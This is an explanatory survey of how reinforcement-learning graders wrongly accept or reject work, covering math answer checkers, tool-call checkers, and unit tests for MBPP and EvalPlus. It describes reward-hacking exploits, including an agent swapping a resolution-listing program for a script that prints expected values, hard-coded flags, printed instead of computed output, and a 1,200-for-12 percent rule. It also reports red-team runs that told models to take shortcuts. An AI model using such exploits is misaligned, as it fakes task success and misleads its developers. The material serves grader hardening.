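# Testing reward functions for false acceptance and false rejection

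## How an automated grader can be too lenient or too strict

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. For large language models, the scores once came mainly from a second model trained on people's preferences. In a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the attempt, for example by comparing the model's final answer with an answer key or running the model's code against a set of tests. Many papers call such a program a verifier, but "grader" is plainer and also covers a language model that does the same job.

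These rewards are cheap and need no human annotators. Much of the evidence in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), goes against what they describe as a widespread assumption among developers that these rewards are hard to game.

A grader is too lenient when it accepts work that fails the task, and too strict when it rejects work that succeeds. Leniency gets more attention because it makes reward hacking possible. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by exploiting a way to satisfy its particular grader without doing the task. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on such solutions. When the research group Epoch AI interviewed people about training environments, they consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a key mark of quality.

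### The reward loop

In a training step, the model being trained, called the policy, makes several attempts at one task, and the grader gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 or 0. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the group's average and makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, none is above or below average, so the group provides no training signal.

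In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote 520 programs that generate picture puzzles and compute the answers. One of the simplest picks two angles of a triangle, such as 55° and 70°, calculates that the third is 55°, and draws the triangle with that third angle unlabelled. The model receives the picture and the question and writes eight responses. The grader checks whether each response matches the stored answer and follows the requested format. If three of the eight pass, training makes those three more likely and the other five less likely.

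This calculation uses only the grader's score, so if one of the three passing responses is wrong, it counts as much as the other two. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

### Intended verdicts and error rates

Calling a grader wrong requires a standard to hold it against. The intended verdict on an attempt is what a perfect grader would say about it, given what the task's designer wanted. That already involves a choice, as Gupta and Joshi point out. If the designer cares about valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps deserves no reward, and a grader that looks only at the answer will pay for it anyway. Setting the intended verdict against the grader's own gives four outcomes:

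| | Grader rewards the attempt | Grader refuses the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended verdict: correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection (false negative) |
| **Intended verdict: wrong** | False acceptance (false positive) | Correct rejection |

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) defines the false acceptance rate as the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts, and the false rejection rate as the share of correct attempts that it rejects. The false rejection rate therefore can't be computed on a test set with no correct attempts, and a grader that rejects everything can look flawless on such a set.

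Graders also crash, time out or fail to parse what they receive. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) counts these failures separately from refusals and reports coverage, the share of inputs on which the grader returns any verdict. Without that figure, a grader that crashed on every wrong answer would still score a false acceptance rate of zero, and the crashes would not show.

Both errors occur in published tasks. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, reviewed the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected roughly a third as broken. In CRUST-Bench, an agent could pass one task by hard-coding a flag value, because the grader never checked whether the underlying computation had run. In SWE-bench Pro, one grader required log-message formats that the instructions never specified, so a correct solution could fail.

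In Gupta and Joshi's reading of the literature, whether a grader is too lenient or too strict depends on what it checks and who built it. Rules that match answers err mostly by rejecting correct work, while language models acting as judges err mostly by accepting wrong work. Their survey includes exceptions to both patterns.

### Why leniency costs more on hard tasks

The share of rewards that go to wrong work depends on how often the model succeeds, as well as on the grader's error rates. Suppose a grader has a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 10%, and 10% of attempts at a task are correct. Out of 10,000 attempts, 1,000 are correct and the grader rewards 900 of them. The other 9,000 are wrong and the grader rewards 450 of them. So a third of the 1,350 rewards go to wrong work.

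With the same grader and a harder task, the proportions get much worse:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Correct and rewarded, per 10,000 | Wrong and rewarded, per 10,000 | Share of rewards that pay for wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |

Write *p* for the share of attempts that are correct, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. The share of rewards that pay for wrong work is then

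*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)*p*].

As *p* shrinks, the wrongly rewarded attempts stay about as numerous as before, while the genuine successes all but vanish.

On the hardest task in the table, removing every false rejection would lower the share of rewards that go to wrong work only from 85% to 83%. Cutting false acceptance from 5% to 1% would lower it to 52%, and getting it back to one in three would require a false acceptance rate of about 0.45%. A grader that is good enough for a task the model solves half the time can therefore be nearly useless on one it almost never solves. The Youden index, a common summary that subtracts both error rates from one, does not capture this. Swapping the two rates in the 10% example leaves the index at 0.85 but raises the share of rewards for wrong work from 33% to 49%.

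A grader that is too strict instead withholds reward from correct attempts, which are already rare on a hard task. GRPO even makes a rejected correct attempt less likely if others in its group earned a reward. Real errors are also less evenly spread than the arithmetic above assumes. A false rejection rate of 10% may mean that the grader rejects one particular method every time, in which case the model can never earn a reward by using it.

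### Where a probe gets its intended verdict

Measuring a grader's false acceptance or false rejection rate requires attempts whose intended verdict is known. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that trainers generally cannot detect accepted errors from what they can observe during RLVR. Builders therefore test the grader with probes, which are attempts made for that purpose. Some probes are near-misses, which look like solutions but fail the task in a specific way. Others are alternative valid completions, which are correct but differ in form or method from the reference solution supplied with the task.

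The underlying difficulty is that specifying what a program should output can be expensive or hard, which software engineers call the oracle problem. Most of the methods grader builders use to get around it come from software testing.

The easiest way to find a grader's errors is to edit a known answer so that the correct verdict is clear without anyone having to judge it, an application of metamorphic testing. Xin makes some edits that preserve the answer's meaning, such as adding a full stop. A grader that accepts an expression but rejects it with a full stop added has made a false rejection. Other edits change the meaning. If the answer is 10,000, then 10,001 is wrong, yet one of the graders Xin tested accepted it because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand. Some cases still need judgement. If a grader was never claimed to extract answers from surrounding markup, rejecting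 an answer with markup around it is arguably not an error, so Xin publishes a list of what each grader is claimed to handle and invites others to contest it.

Mutation testing starts from something correct and damages it. In software, the tester typically plants small bugs in a program and sees whether the tests fail. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) applied the idea to 40 tasks with scientific outputs such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. Rajan damaged the reference solutions' outputs by scaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting them short or filling them with constants, then ran the 780 damaged versions through the real graders. Five of the 40 graders accepted output that was clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it still gave full reward after Rajan replaced the locations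 of the optima with "not a number".

A damaged answer used to test a grader must be wrong enough that the grader should clearly reject it, and it may take a specialist to decide how wrong that is. One of the five graders accepted a map scaled by 1.34. Rajan did not fix that grader because a specialist would first have to decide how much the mapping method can be allowed to underestimate.

Differential testing runs two things side by side, such as two graders, and looks for disagreement. Ray paired deliberately buggy graders with stricter versions and gave both the same responses. If a grader that takes the first number anywhere in the text accepts a response, and one that reads only the marked final answer rejects it, the looser grader probably has a bug. But the strict grader only approximates the intended verdict, so it may be the one that is wrong.

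A grader can also run an attempt and a reference program on the same inputs and compare their outputs. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask a model to rebuild an existing program from examples of its inputs and outputs, then compare the two programs on inputs the model never saw. In one task, the example is a gear with six teeth, and the rebuilt program must also produce one with eighteen. A grader that checks only the structure of the output can accept a program that returns the same output for every input, and one that requires a byte-for-byte match can reject an equivalent output with a different layout.

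A patch that behaves differently from the reference solution may still be correct, so the difference needs review. Rajan took 873 code patches from a public training set, all of which had passed their tests, and ran each alongside the gold patch, the reference solution for a code repair. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the gold patch on a case described in the bug report. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear.

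Models can also search for exploits. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks by taking shortcuts. The models found exploits in 323 of the tasks (16%) without access to the graders' code. One task requires a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. To exploit it, an agent replaced the program that lists resolutions with a script that prints the three expected values.

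An attacking model sometimes solves the task despite its instructions, so a pass alone does not prove a false acceptance. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to classify the 4,848 passing runs, and it labeled 75% as exploits. They then checked 49 of the affected environments by hand and found no false alarms. In Rajan's tests on code repair, an attacker that had not seen the gold patch reproduced it in 28 of 91 passing attempts. Counting every pass as an exploit would have misclassified those 28 correct repairs.

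Human labelling is still needed for attempts that no construction covers, and as a check on the other methods. Rajan read 20 suspect patches and labelled whether each behaved like the gold patch before running any comparison. The labels agreed with the executed comparison on all 20. The reliability of a label depends on the reader, though. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, writes from experience with Terminal-Bench that a reviewer should be able to solve the task, and calls the random assignment of reviewers in an earlier version one of the project's mistakes.

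### The minimal two-sided check

Before any of this, builders commonly run a much simpler test to confirm that the reference solution passes and an empty or dummy attempt fails. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for writers of Terminal-Bench tasks, requires both because the tests are not valid if an agent that does nothing can pass, and the task may be impossible if the reference solution fails. Harbor, a framework for running such tasks, has an "Oracle agent" that runs the reference solution, and its documentation notes that a task without a reference solution cannot have this sanity check.

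The dummy attempt varies with the kind of task. Yang and colleagues give each puzzle grader the correct answer and one fixed wrong answer. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) keeps a task only if a dummy submission scores below the top performance threshold. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses random play to test its interactive environments, requiring that 50,000 random steps not beat any level and that a million not beat any level beyond the tutorials.

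Running a correct solution through a grader takes little effort and catches real failures. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write graders for 222 agent tasks. In the records they analysed, between 88% and 96% of each model's false rejections came from graders that rejected every attempt at their task, including the reference solution. A single run of this check would have exposed any of these graders.

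Checking that a grader accepts a finished solution and rejects an empty attempt is a weak test, because the two differ in almost every respect and almost any rule can tell them apart. A grader that looks only for an output file with the right name will pass, but it will also accept a file full of nonsense. A grader that accepts only the reference solution will pass too, but it will reject every other correct answer. Yin and colleagues use that second grader as a baseline for judging sets of probes, since a set must contain valid variants that the grader wrongly rejects.

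*Navital Gym* (2026), a collection of environments for Indian office workflows, shows how little a dummy agent can reveal about a grader. Three scripted agents that read nothing solved 0, 0 and 2 of 50 payment tasks. On the public set of tax tasks, a scripted agent that read everything but made two mistakes scored 80%. Either the mistakes affected few of the tasks or the grader accepted them, and testing the grader with an empty attempt can't show which.

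On the strict side, Bercovich traces many faulty graders to authors who derive the tests from their own solution, so that any other correct approach fails. Rerunning that reference solution will never reveal the problem. Zhong and colleagues had this problem while repairing graders for GPU code. Their automatic repairs blocked real exploits but also a legitimate PyTorch function for compiling code. The reference solution didn't use that function, so it still passed.

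A fuller test adds probes between the two extremes. Yin and colleagues assembled 4,993 probes for their 222 tasks: the reference solutions, 1,344 valid variants, 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attacks. To test the probes, they altered one check at a time in a trusted grader and required each change to alter the verdict on at least one probe. During screening, they discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because of defects in the source materials. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

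Graders still need such testing after careful review before release. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted review and attempts to exploit it, but *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks still needed repair. The most common defect was a mismatch between the instructions and the grader. In one task, the grader required agents to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, but the instructions did not mention this.

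## Checkers of mathematical answers and tool calls

Some of the simplest graders compare a short answer with an answer key. Gupta and Joshi call them answer checkers and describe how they extract the final answer from a response, normalise it, and test whether it is equivalent to the one in the key. They are used mainly for mathematics. A similar program can check a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that a model writes to make other software do something, such as send an email.

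Checkers of mathematical answers and tool calls need testing even though they look simple, because one checker can accept a correct answer that another rejects. Much of this disagreement comes from formatting, but some arises because builders want different things, which can make it hard to say which checker is wrong.

### Extraction, normalisation and comparison

A response may run to several pages, so the checker first has to find the answer in it. Developers often tell the model to put the answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a checker from a reinforcement learning framework, looks for the last box in the response. If there is none, it looks for a phrase such as "the answer is" and takes what follows. If it finds neither, it takes the last number. It would therefore take 3 from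 a response that ends "they have 12 apples, shared among 3 children", wrongly rejecting the response if the correct answer is 12 and wrongly accepting it if the correct answer is 3.

The program also extracts the answer from the key in the same way. If the key is an unboxed LaTeX fraction for one half, the program falls back to the last number and records the correct answer as 2. It then rewards an answer of 2 but not an answer of one half. Keys that contain only whole numbers or boxed answers avoid the problem. Running a boxed one half through the checker as a reference solution would expose the error.

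Stricter extraction can instead reject correct answers. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, used to require each answer to end with a fixed sentence that began "Final answer is". Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of correct responses that the old checker could not read, including one that ended with "he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box. Hugging Face replaced the checker with its own library, Math-Verify, and regraded all 3,751 models. The models gained an average of 61 correct answers out of 1,324 problems. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because they usually box their answers and the old checker could not extract boxed answers.

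A higher score doesn't by itself show that every newly accepted answer is correct, since a more lenient checker also raises scores. But the examples Hugging Face lists are clear false rejections. Although they come from evaluation, a model trained with the same checker would have received no reward for the same correct answers.

Normalisation removes differences that should not matter, such as spaces, LaTeX sizing commands and units. This is safe only if the removed text carries no meaning. ModelScope's list of units includes "monkey", "soldier" and "pie", presumably because these are things counted in word problems. It also includes single letters such as m for metres and g for grams, which the program removes even when they are variables. As a result, *m* + 2 and *g* + 2 both become +2 and count as the same answer.

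The last step compares the two results and accepts the answer if their text matches. Otherwise, most checkers compare numbers within a tolerance and use the algebra library SymPy to test whether one expression can be simplified into the other. The old leaderboard checker had no tolerance, so it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers.

### What a relative tolerance accepts

Many checkers use a relative tolerance of 0.0001. They accept a model's answer *x* for a reference answer *y* if

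|*x* − *y*| ≤ 0.0001 × max(|*x*|, |*y*|).

The checker rejects an answer of 1,001 when the reference is 1,000, because the gap of 1 is larger than the 0.1001 the rule allows. It accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, because the rule then allows a gap of 1.0001. For a reference of one million, it accepts any whole number within 100.

Xin measured this effect on a checker that tries numerical comparison and then SymPy. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems, which often have large whole-number answers. But when the reference is zero, the rule allows no gap, so it rejects a numerical answer of 0.000000000001.

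The AReaL training framework from inclusionAI uses the same tolerance. According to a comment in its code, the tolerance has a significant effect on results for GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. A disabled alternative below the comment would round the model's answer to a whole number whenever the reference is a whole number, and would reject 10,001 when the reference is 10,000.

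Both frameworks also accept an answer that equals the reference multiplied or divided by 100, so that 50% matches 0.5. Neither checks whether the question involves a percentage. If the correct answer to a counting problem is 12, a model can answer 1,200 or 0.12 and still earn the reward.

Rules like these spread because developers reuse one another's code. According to a note at the top of inclusionAI's file, most of its logic comes from the release of the MATH benchmark, with parts from four other projects. ModelScope adapted its checker from the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. A tolerance that does little harm in a benchmark of small numbers can therefore be copied into the reward function for a dataset with many large numbers.

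### Xin's audit of four checkers

Reading code can reveal a fault, but not how many answers it affects. To measure that, Xin rewrote answers without changing their meaning. The rewrites included adding a full stop or a line break, and replacing one LaTeX fraction command with another that prints a larger fraction.

Xin audited four checkers using 43 transformations and 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts. Two checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, one for plain expressions and one for LaTeX. The third cleaned up the text and compared strings, and the fourth was the SymPy-based checker with the tolerance problem.

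An earlier report found that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed the rejections to LaTeX parsing. Xin found that acceptance on identical inputs ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, depending on the checker. Even the two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. The 94% figure therefore applies only to the program tested, and changing a single setting can greatly change which answers a checker accepts.

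Difficult mathematics caused few of the failures. For Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures on inputs it was supposed to handle. Both configurations accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Xin tested version 0.9.0, which was released in January 2026 according to PyPI's *recent updates for math-verify*. Hugging Face had announced almost a year earlier that the library had fixed the leaderboard's problems.

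This kind of failure is easy to repair. ModelScope's checker deletes line breaks and final full stops before comparing answers, even though it mishandles units and tolerances. The failure's effect on training depends on the extraction step, because a checker that extracts only the contents of a box is unaffected by a full stop outside it. Xin did not train any models, and does not estimate the effect on their scores because real responses do not contain the 43 kinds of rewriting in equal numbers.

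Xin also distinguished rejections from failures to return a verdict. The other three checkers all judged 31,266 of the equivalent pairs, but the SymPy-based checker returned a verdict on only 27,299 of them, or 87%. It disagreed with the string-comparison checker on only 0.4% of the pairs that both judged.

Developers need to distinguish crashes from wrong rejections because they fix crashes by handling errors and wrong rejections by changing the rules. Xin found that checkers with similar overall error rates failed for opposite reasons, so a developer could not choose the right repair from the overall rate alone. Training code can also make the two hard to distinguish. When the time limit in inclusionAI's code is on, the program stops any symbolic comparison that takes longer than a second and returns "not equal", so the model gets the same zero reward as it would for a wrong answer.

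### Faulty checker or unclear specification

When a checker rejects an answer because of its format, the task may be at fault for not specifying which format to use. Xin counted a rejection as a defect only if the answer's format was listed as supported by that checker.

The checkers differ widely on formats that their documentation leaves unclear. Xin's results for three of them show the share of correct answers that each accepted:

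| Format of the correct answer | Math-Verify, plain expressions | Math-Verify, LaTeX | String comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a box | 8% | 75% | 0% |
| In scientific notation | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| With a unit | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| After "The answer is" | 28% | 40% | 49% |
| With a percent sign | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The SymPy-based checker returned no verdict on boxed answers or scientific notation. Xin treats all of these results as undocumented differences between checkers, not defects. The string-comparison checker also rejected all 2,062 fractions that were not in lowest terms and all 634 rewritten sets. These rejections are not defects either, because its developers never claimed that it could handle such answers.

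Deciding whether a format belongs on the list takes judgement. For example, 12/36 equals an answer key's 1/3, but it is wrong if the problem asks for a fraction in lowest terms. Xin's paper is inconsistent about this case. It includes unreduced fractions among the rewrites that preserve meaning, but elsewhere calls them mathematically non-equivalent.

The list helps a developer decide whether to repair the checker or change the instructions to the model. It is less useful for judging the effect on training, because a model that correctly answers 12/36 loses its reward whether or not the checker's makers promised to accept unreduced fractions. Anyone measuring the false rejection rate for a particular training run therefore has to count rejections of correct answers in unsupported forms too.

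Some rejections are deliberate. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the library accepts the interval (1, 2) if the key is the inequality 1 < *x* < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality if the key is the interval. Otherwise, a model asked to solve an inequality could copy it from the question and earn the reward without solving it. Developers can turn this protection off.

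Hugging Face also recommends stricter settings for rewards than for evaluation. Math-Verify can repair malformed LaTeX, for instance by reading "frac13" as one third, but the documentation advises developers to turn those repairs off during training so that models learn to write valid LaTeX. The same answer can therefore earn credit in a benchmark but not in training. This is a false rejection only if valid LaTeX is not part of the task.

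### Ray's faulty checkers

Xin's rewrites mainly expose checkers that are too strict. Ray looked for leniency by pairing deliberately faulty checkers with stricter ones for simple arithmetic, JSON tool calls, and short Python functions.

The faults resemble ordinary programming mistakes. The faulty arithmetic checker takes the first number in a response as the answer, so it accepts a response that mentions the right number and then gives a different final answer. The faulty tool-call checker confirms that the required fields are present but doesn't check their contents, so it accepts a request to email the wrong person. If a request gives the same field twice with different values, the parser keeps one and the checker never receives the other. The faulty code checker runs only the tests visible to the model, and also accepts a program that prints the expected output without computing it.

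Over ten runs with different random samples, the faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict checkers accepted none of them. Ray then added the missing checks one at a time and recorded how many wrong attempts still passed:

| Family | Wrong attempts | Wrong attempts accepted after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | First number anywhere: 100; require a marked final answer: 28; reject contradictory answers: 28; compare numbers tightly: 0 |
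| Tool calls | 500 | Required fields only: 437; check the tool's name: 374; check the values: 187; reject extra fields: 124; reject duplicate fields: 62; require exactly one JSON object: 0 |
| Python functions | 100 | Accept printed output: 55; require returned values: 26; add hidden tests: 0; check the function's name: 0; add a time limit: 0 |

A developer can use a table like this to decide what to repair first. Requiring a marked final answer removed most of the false acceptances in arithmetic, and checking the values in a tool call removed half of those that then remained. The order of the repairs affects how many false acceptances each one removes. The check for contradictory answers removed none, but it came after the requirement for a marked answer, which may already have caught the cases it would have found.

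The percentages are weak evidence of how lenient real checkers are, because Ray planted the faults and then wrote attempts to trigger them. This is clearest in the tool-call results. Ray used eight kinds of wrong tool call, and 500 attempts divided evenly among them would be about 62 of each. Every step in that row removes about 62 attempts or three times that number. The starting figure of 87% is close to seven eighths, the rate for a checker that accepts seven of the eight kinds. With a different mix of wrong calls, the same checker would have a different false acceptance rate.

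The strict checkers' perfect scores also need careful interpretation. Ray wrote these checkers, which stand in for the intended verdict, with the same faults in mind that the probes test. Every probe for tool calls and Python functions was a wrong answer, so the test could not measure false rejection in those two families. For example, a strict checker that requires exactly one JSON object may reject a valid tool call because the model put a sentence before it.

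Ray also tested how easily a simple search could exploit the faults. One program sampled responses from a fixed set of templates, kept those that earned a high reward, altered them and tried again. Against the faulty arithmetic checker, it reached an average reward of 0.97, while the strict checker accepted 15% of the responses. In a separate test, a search found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. The template sets were small and already contained exploits, so Ray does not use these figures to estimate how quickly a language model would find one.

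### Testing existing libraries

Ray then gave 100 of the arithmetic responses, 40 correct and 60 wrong, to two checkers built on existing software. Both accepted all 40 correct responses. Math-Verify also accepted 10 of the wrong ones, while the checker built on SymPy accepted none of them.

All 10 of the wrong responses that Math-Verify accepted mentioned the correct number in a sentence but never marked it as the final answer. Ray's rules require a mark, so these count as false acceptances. Hugging Face designed Math-Verify to find answers in any format because the old leaderboard had rejected correct responses that lacked a fixed phrase. This flexibility fixed the leaderboard but causes errors under Ray's rules, and only the task's designer can decide which rules apply.

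The SymPy-based checker did better partly because it parsed fewer responses. It failed to parse 24 of the 100, compared with 10 for Math-Verify. Both checkers accepted every correct response, so all of these failures were on wrong ones. Of the 60 wrong responses, the SymPy-based checker rejected 36 after comparing answers and failed to parse the other 24.

Parsing fewer formats did no visible harm here because all 40 correct responses used formats that the checker could parse, but other correct responses might not. Ray recommends reporting the false acceptance rate together with coverage and the share of all responses that the checker accepts, so that developers can see when a checker has become safer only by parsing fewer formats.

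In one test, jsonschema, a library that checks whether JSON has the right structure, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls. It could not parse any of them, so its coverage was zero, and the test doesn't show whether it would reject a tool call that it could parse but that had the wrong contents.

### Correct answers among a model's rejected responses

Xin and Ray constructed the responses they tested, whereas Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined responses that a model had written and a checker had rejected. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. They graded the responses with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training frameworks, and kept the boxed answers it marked wrong.

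Two language models then reviewed each rejected answer, and Xu and colleagues counted it as correct only if both models judged it correct. By this standard, 87,000 of about 226,000 rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of these and found one mistake. Because they sampled only answers that both models had approved, their check shows that the approvals were reliable but not how many correct answers the models missed.

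The 38.5% figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The 87,000 responses it counts are about 9% of the one million generated, four for each of 250,000 problems.

The false rejection rate is the share of all correct responses that the checker rejects, which neither number measures. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate. If the other 774,000 or so responses were all correct and the checker accepted them, it rejected 87,000 of about 861,000 correct responses, or 10%. If some of those responses were wrong or had no box, the rate was higher. Some methods for correcting noisy rewards take the false rejection rate as an input, and using 38.5% would make them overcorrect badly.

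The 38.5% figure also depends on how often the model answers correctly. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and every wrong one. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 problems right, the checker rejects 80 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, so 29% of its rejections are mistakes. If the model gets only 20% right, the same checker rejects 20 correct answers and 800 wrong ones, so 2% of its rejections are mistakes.

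The causes were broader than in Xin's audit. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the cases into seven groups. Differences in wording were the most common, followed by formatting and notation. In one example, the key is "Any odd number of participants" and the model answers "odd". In another, the question is whether a slow clock or a stopped one shows the right time more often. The key is a full sentence, and the model answers "stopped". A checker that compares symbols cannot recognise such answers as equivalent, even if it handles punctuation well.

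Xin presents the false rejections among constructed rewrites as a lower bound on those among real responses, because real responses also differ in ways that the rewrites leave out. The lower bound holds for the kinds of error, but not necessarily for their rate. For example, a model that always boxes its answers and never adds a full stop inside the box will avoid the most common failure in Xin's audit. Constructed rewrites are better for finding faults in a checker than for measuring how much those faults affect a particular model, which is better done with a sample of real rejections.

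Some of the rejections that Xu and colleagues count as errors are debatable. They accept 1.3% when the answer key has 1.27%, but 1.3% would be wrong if the question asked for two decimal places. They also accept *k* < −5 when the key has the interval from minus infinity to −5. Math-Verify rejects this combination by default, to stop models from copying an inequality from the question. A narrower rule could accept an inequality only when the variable stands alone, which would accept solved inequalities and still reject most copied ones.

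### A second checker for rejected answers

Xu and colleagues also measured false rejection during training, on 5,000 difficult problems with eight responses to each. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected all eight responses for about half of the problems, while the language models labeled all eight wrong for only 35%. For the remaining 15%, the model being trained had solved the problem at least once, but every response earned zero reward, which gave GRPO no training signal.

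Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks answers Prime Verifier has rejected. The authors trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong ones. Its input is the question, the answer key and the answer from the model being trained, and its output is "True" or "False". Because it runs only on rejected answers, it adds just 6% overhead to training. A version that reasoned before replying performed about as well, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

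This arrangement can correct only false rejections, because the second checker reviews only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. Prime Verifier's false acceptances remain, and the second checker may add new ones. A second check of this kind would not affect inclusionAI's rule that accepts 1,200 for 12, for instance. Builders who add one should also test the combined grader on near-misses, since a second checker that always returns "True" would look perfect on a test with only correct answers.

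Adding the second checker improved training most where Prime Verifier was weakest. The authors assembled 250 problems whose answers are hard to check, each of which had caused at least one false rejection. On these, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.6% after training with Prime Verifier alone and 68.7% after training with both checkers. Its scores on three standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point, up on two and down on the third. On the hard-to-check problems, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics scored 62.7% with Prime Verifier alone and 69.1% with both. Its changes elsewhere ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 4.8.

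The training problems were also ones on which Prime Verifier had made false rejections. On a dataset whose answers are all plain numbers, a second checker would have far fewer wrongly rejected answers to recover. In the code experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a grader that accepted most correct work still provided poor training rewards. The paper sees no conflict with the TinyV results and does not conclude that false acceptances are inherently worse than false rejections.

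## Unit tests for short programs: the MBPP training experiment

Graders check a program with unit tests, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and compares its output with the expected one. They do not compare the program's text with that of a correct program, because two correct programs may not share a single line. Unit tests accept unusual but correct code more readily than an answer checker accepts unusual notation, but they catch a mistake only if one of the inputs triggers it.

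Early work mostly used two collections of short Python tasks. OpenAI's HumanEval has 164 tasks, and Google's MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) has 974, each with three tests. Both began as benchmarks, but researchers also use MBPP's tests as a training reward. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), for example, a program's reward is the share of its task's tests that it passes, minus a penalty if it crashes or times out.

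### A wrong program that passes its tests

MBPP's task 806 asks for the longest run of uppercase letters in a string. This program attempts it:

```python
def max_run_uppercase(test_str):
    cnt = 0
    res = 0
    for idx in range(0, len(test_str)):
        if test_str[idx].isupper():
            cnt += 1
        else:
            res = cnt
            cnt = 0
    if test_str[len(test_str) - 1].isupper():
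        res = cnt
    return res
```

The program counts uppercase letters and saves the count whenever a run ends. It should replace the saved count only if the new one is larger, but it replaces it every time, so two lowercase letters in a row reset the saved count to zero.

| Input | Longest run | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| GeMKSForGERksISBESt | 5 | 5 |
| PrECIOusMOVemENTSYT | 6 | 6 |
| GooGLEFluTTER | 4 | 4 |
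| Aaa | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows are the task's own tests, and the fourth is an input that exposes the bug. In each of the task's tests, a longest run ends at the last or second-to-last letter of the string, so the last count saved is the right one.

This program is the reference solution in *sanitized mbpp*, not a model's output. MBPP's creators checked this version of the dataset by hand to remove unclear descriptions and broken tests. Confirming that the reference solution passes its tests would not have revealed the problem, because it does pass.

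### How EvalPlus generates more tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool for finding inputs that existing tests miss. The researchers first applied it to HumanEval, which had an average of 9.6 tests per task.

For each task, ChatGPT received the reference solution and some existing inputs, with a request for difficult or unusual new ones. This produced about 30 starting inputs. A program then altered them according to their type, for instance by adding one to a number, repeating part of a string, or removing an item from a list. It added each valid result to the pool of inputs it could alter, with a target of 1,000 further inputs per task.

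Some altered inputs make no sense for the task, such as a negative length. The researchers wrote explicit input conditions for 83 of the tasks and discarded inputs that violated them. They then ran the reference solution on each remaining input to get the expected output. A model's program passes if it gives the same outputs, which makes this a form of differential testing.

The average number of tests per task rose to 764, and many programs that had passed now failed. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests now outscored it. One of ChatGPT's failed programs was meant to return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. The original inputs happened to produce sorted output, but a new input with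 6, 8 and 1 in both lists produced 8, 1, 6.

Most of the 764 tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 per task and still brought GPT-4's score down to 78.0%. GPT-4 scored 82.9% on tests chosen because they caught small bugs planted in the reference solution, and 78.7% on tests chosen because they caught wrong programs by other models, with only about two more tests per task. Other models' real mistakes were therefore a better guide to GPT-4's mistakes than planted bugs were.

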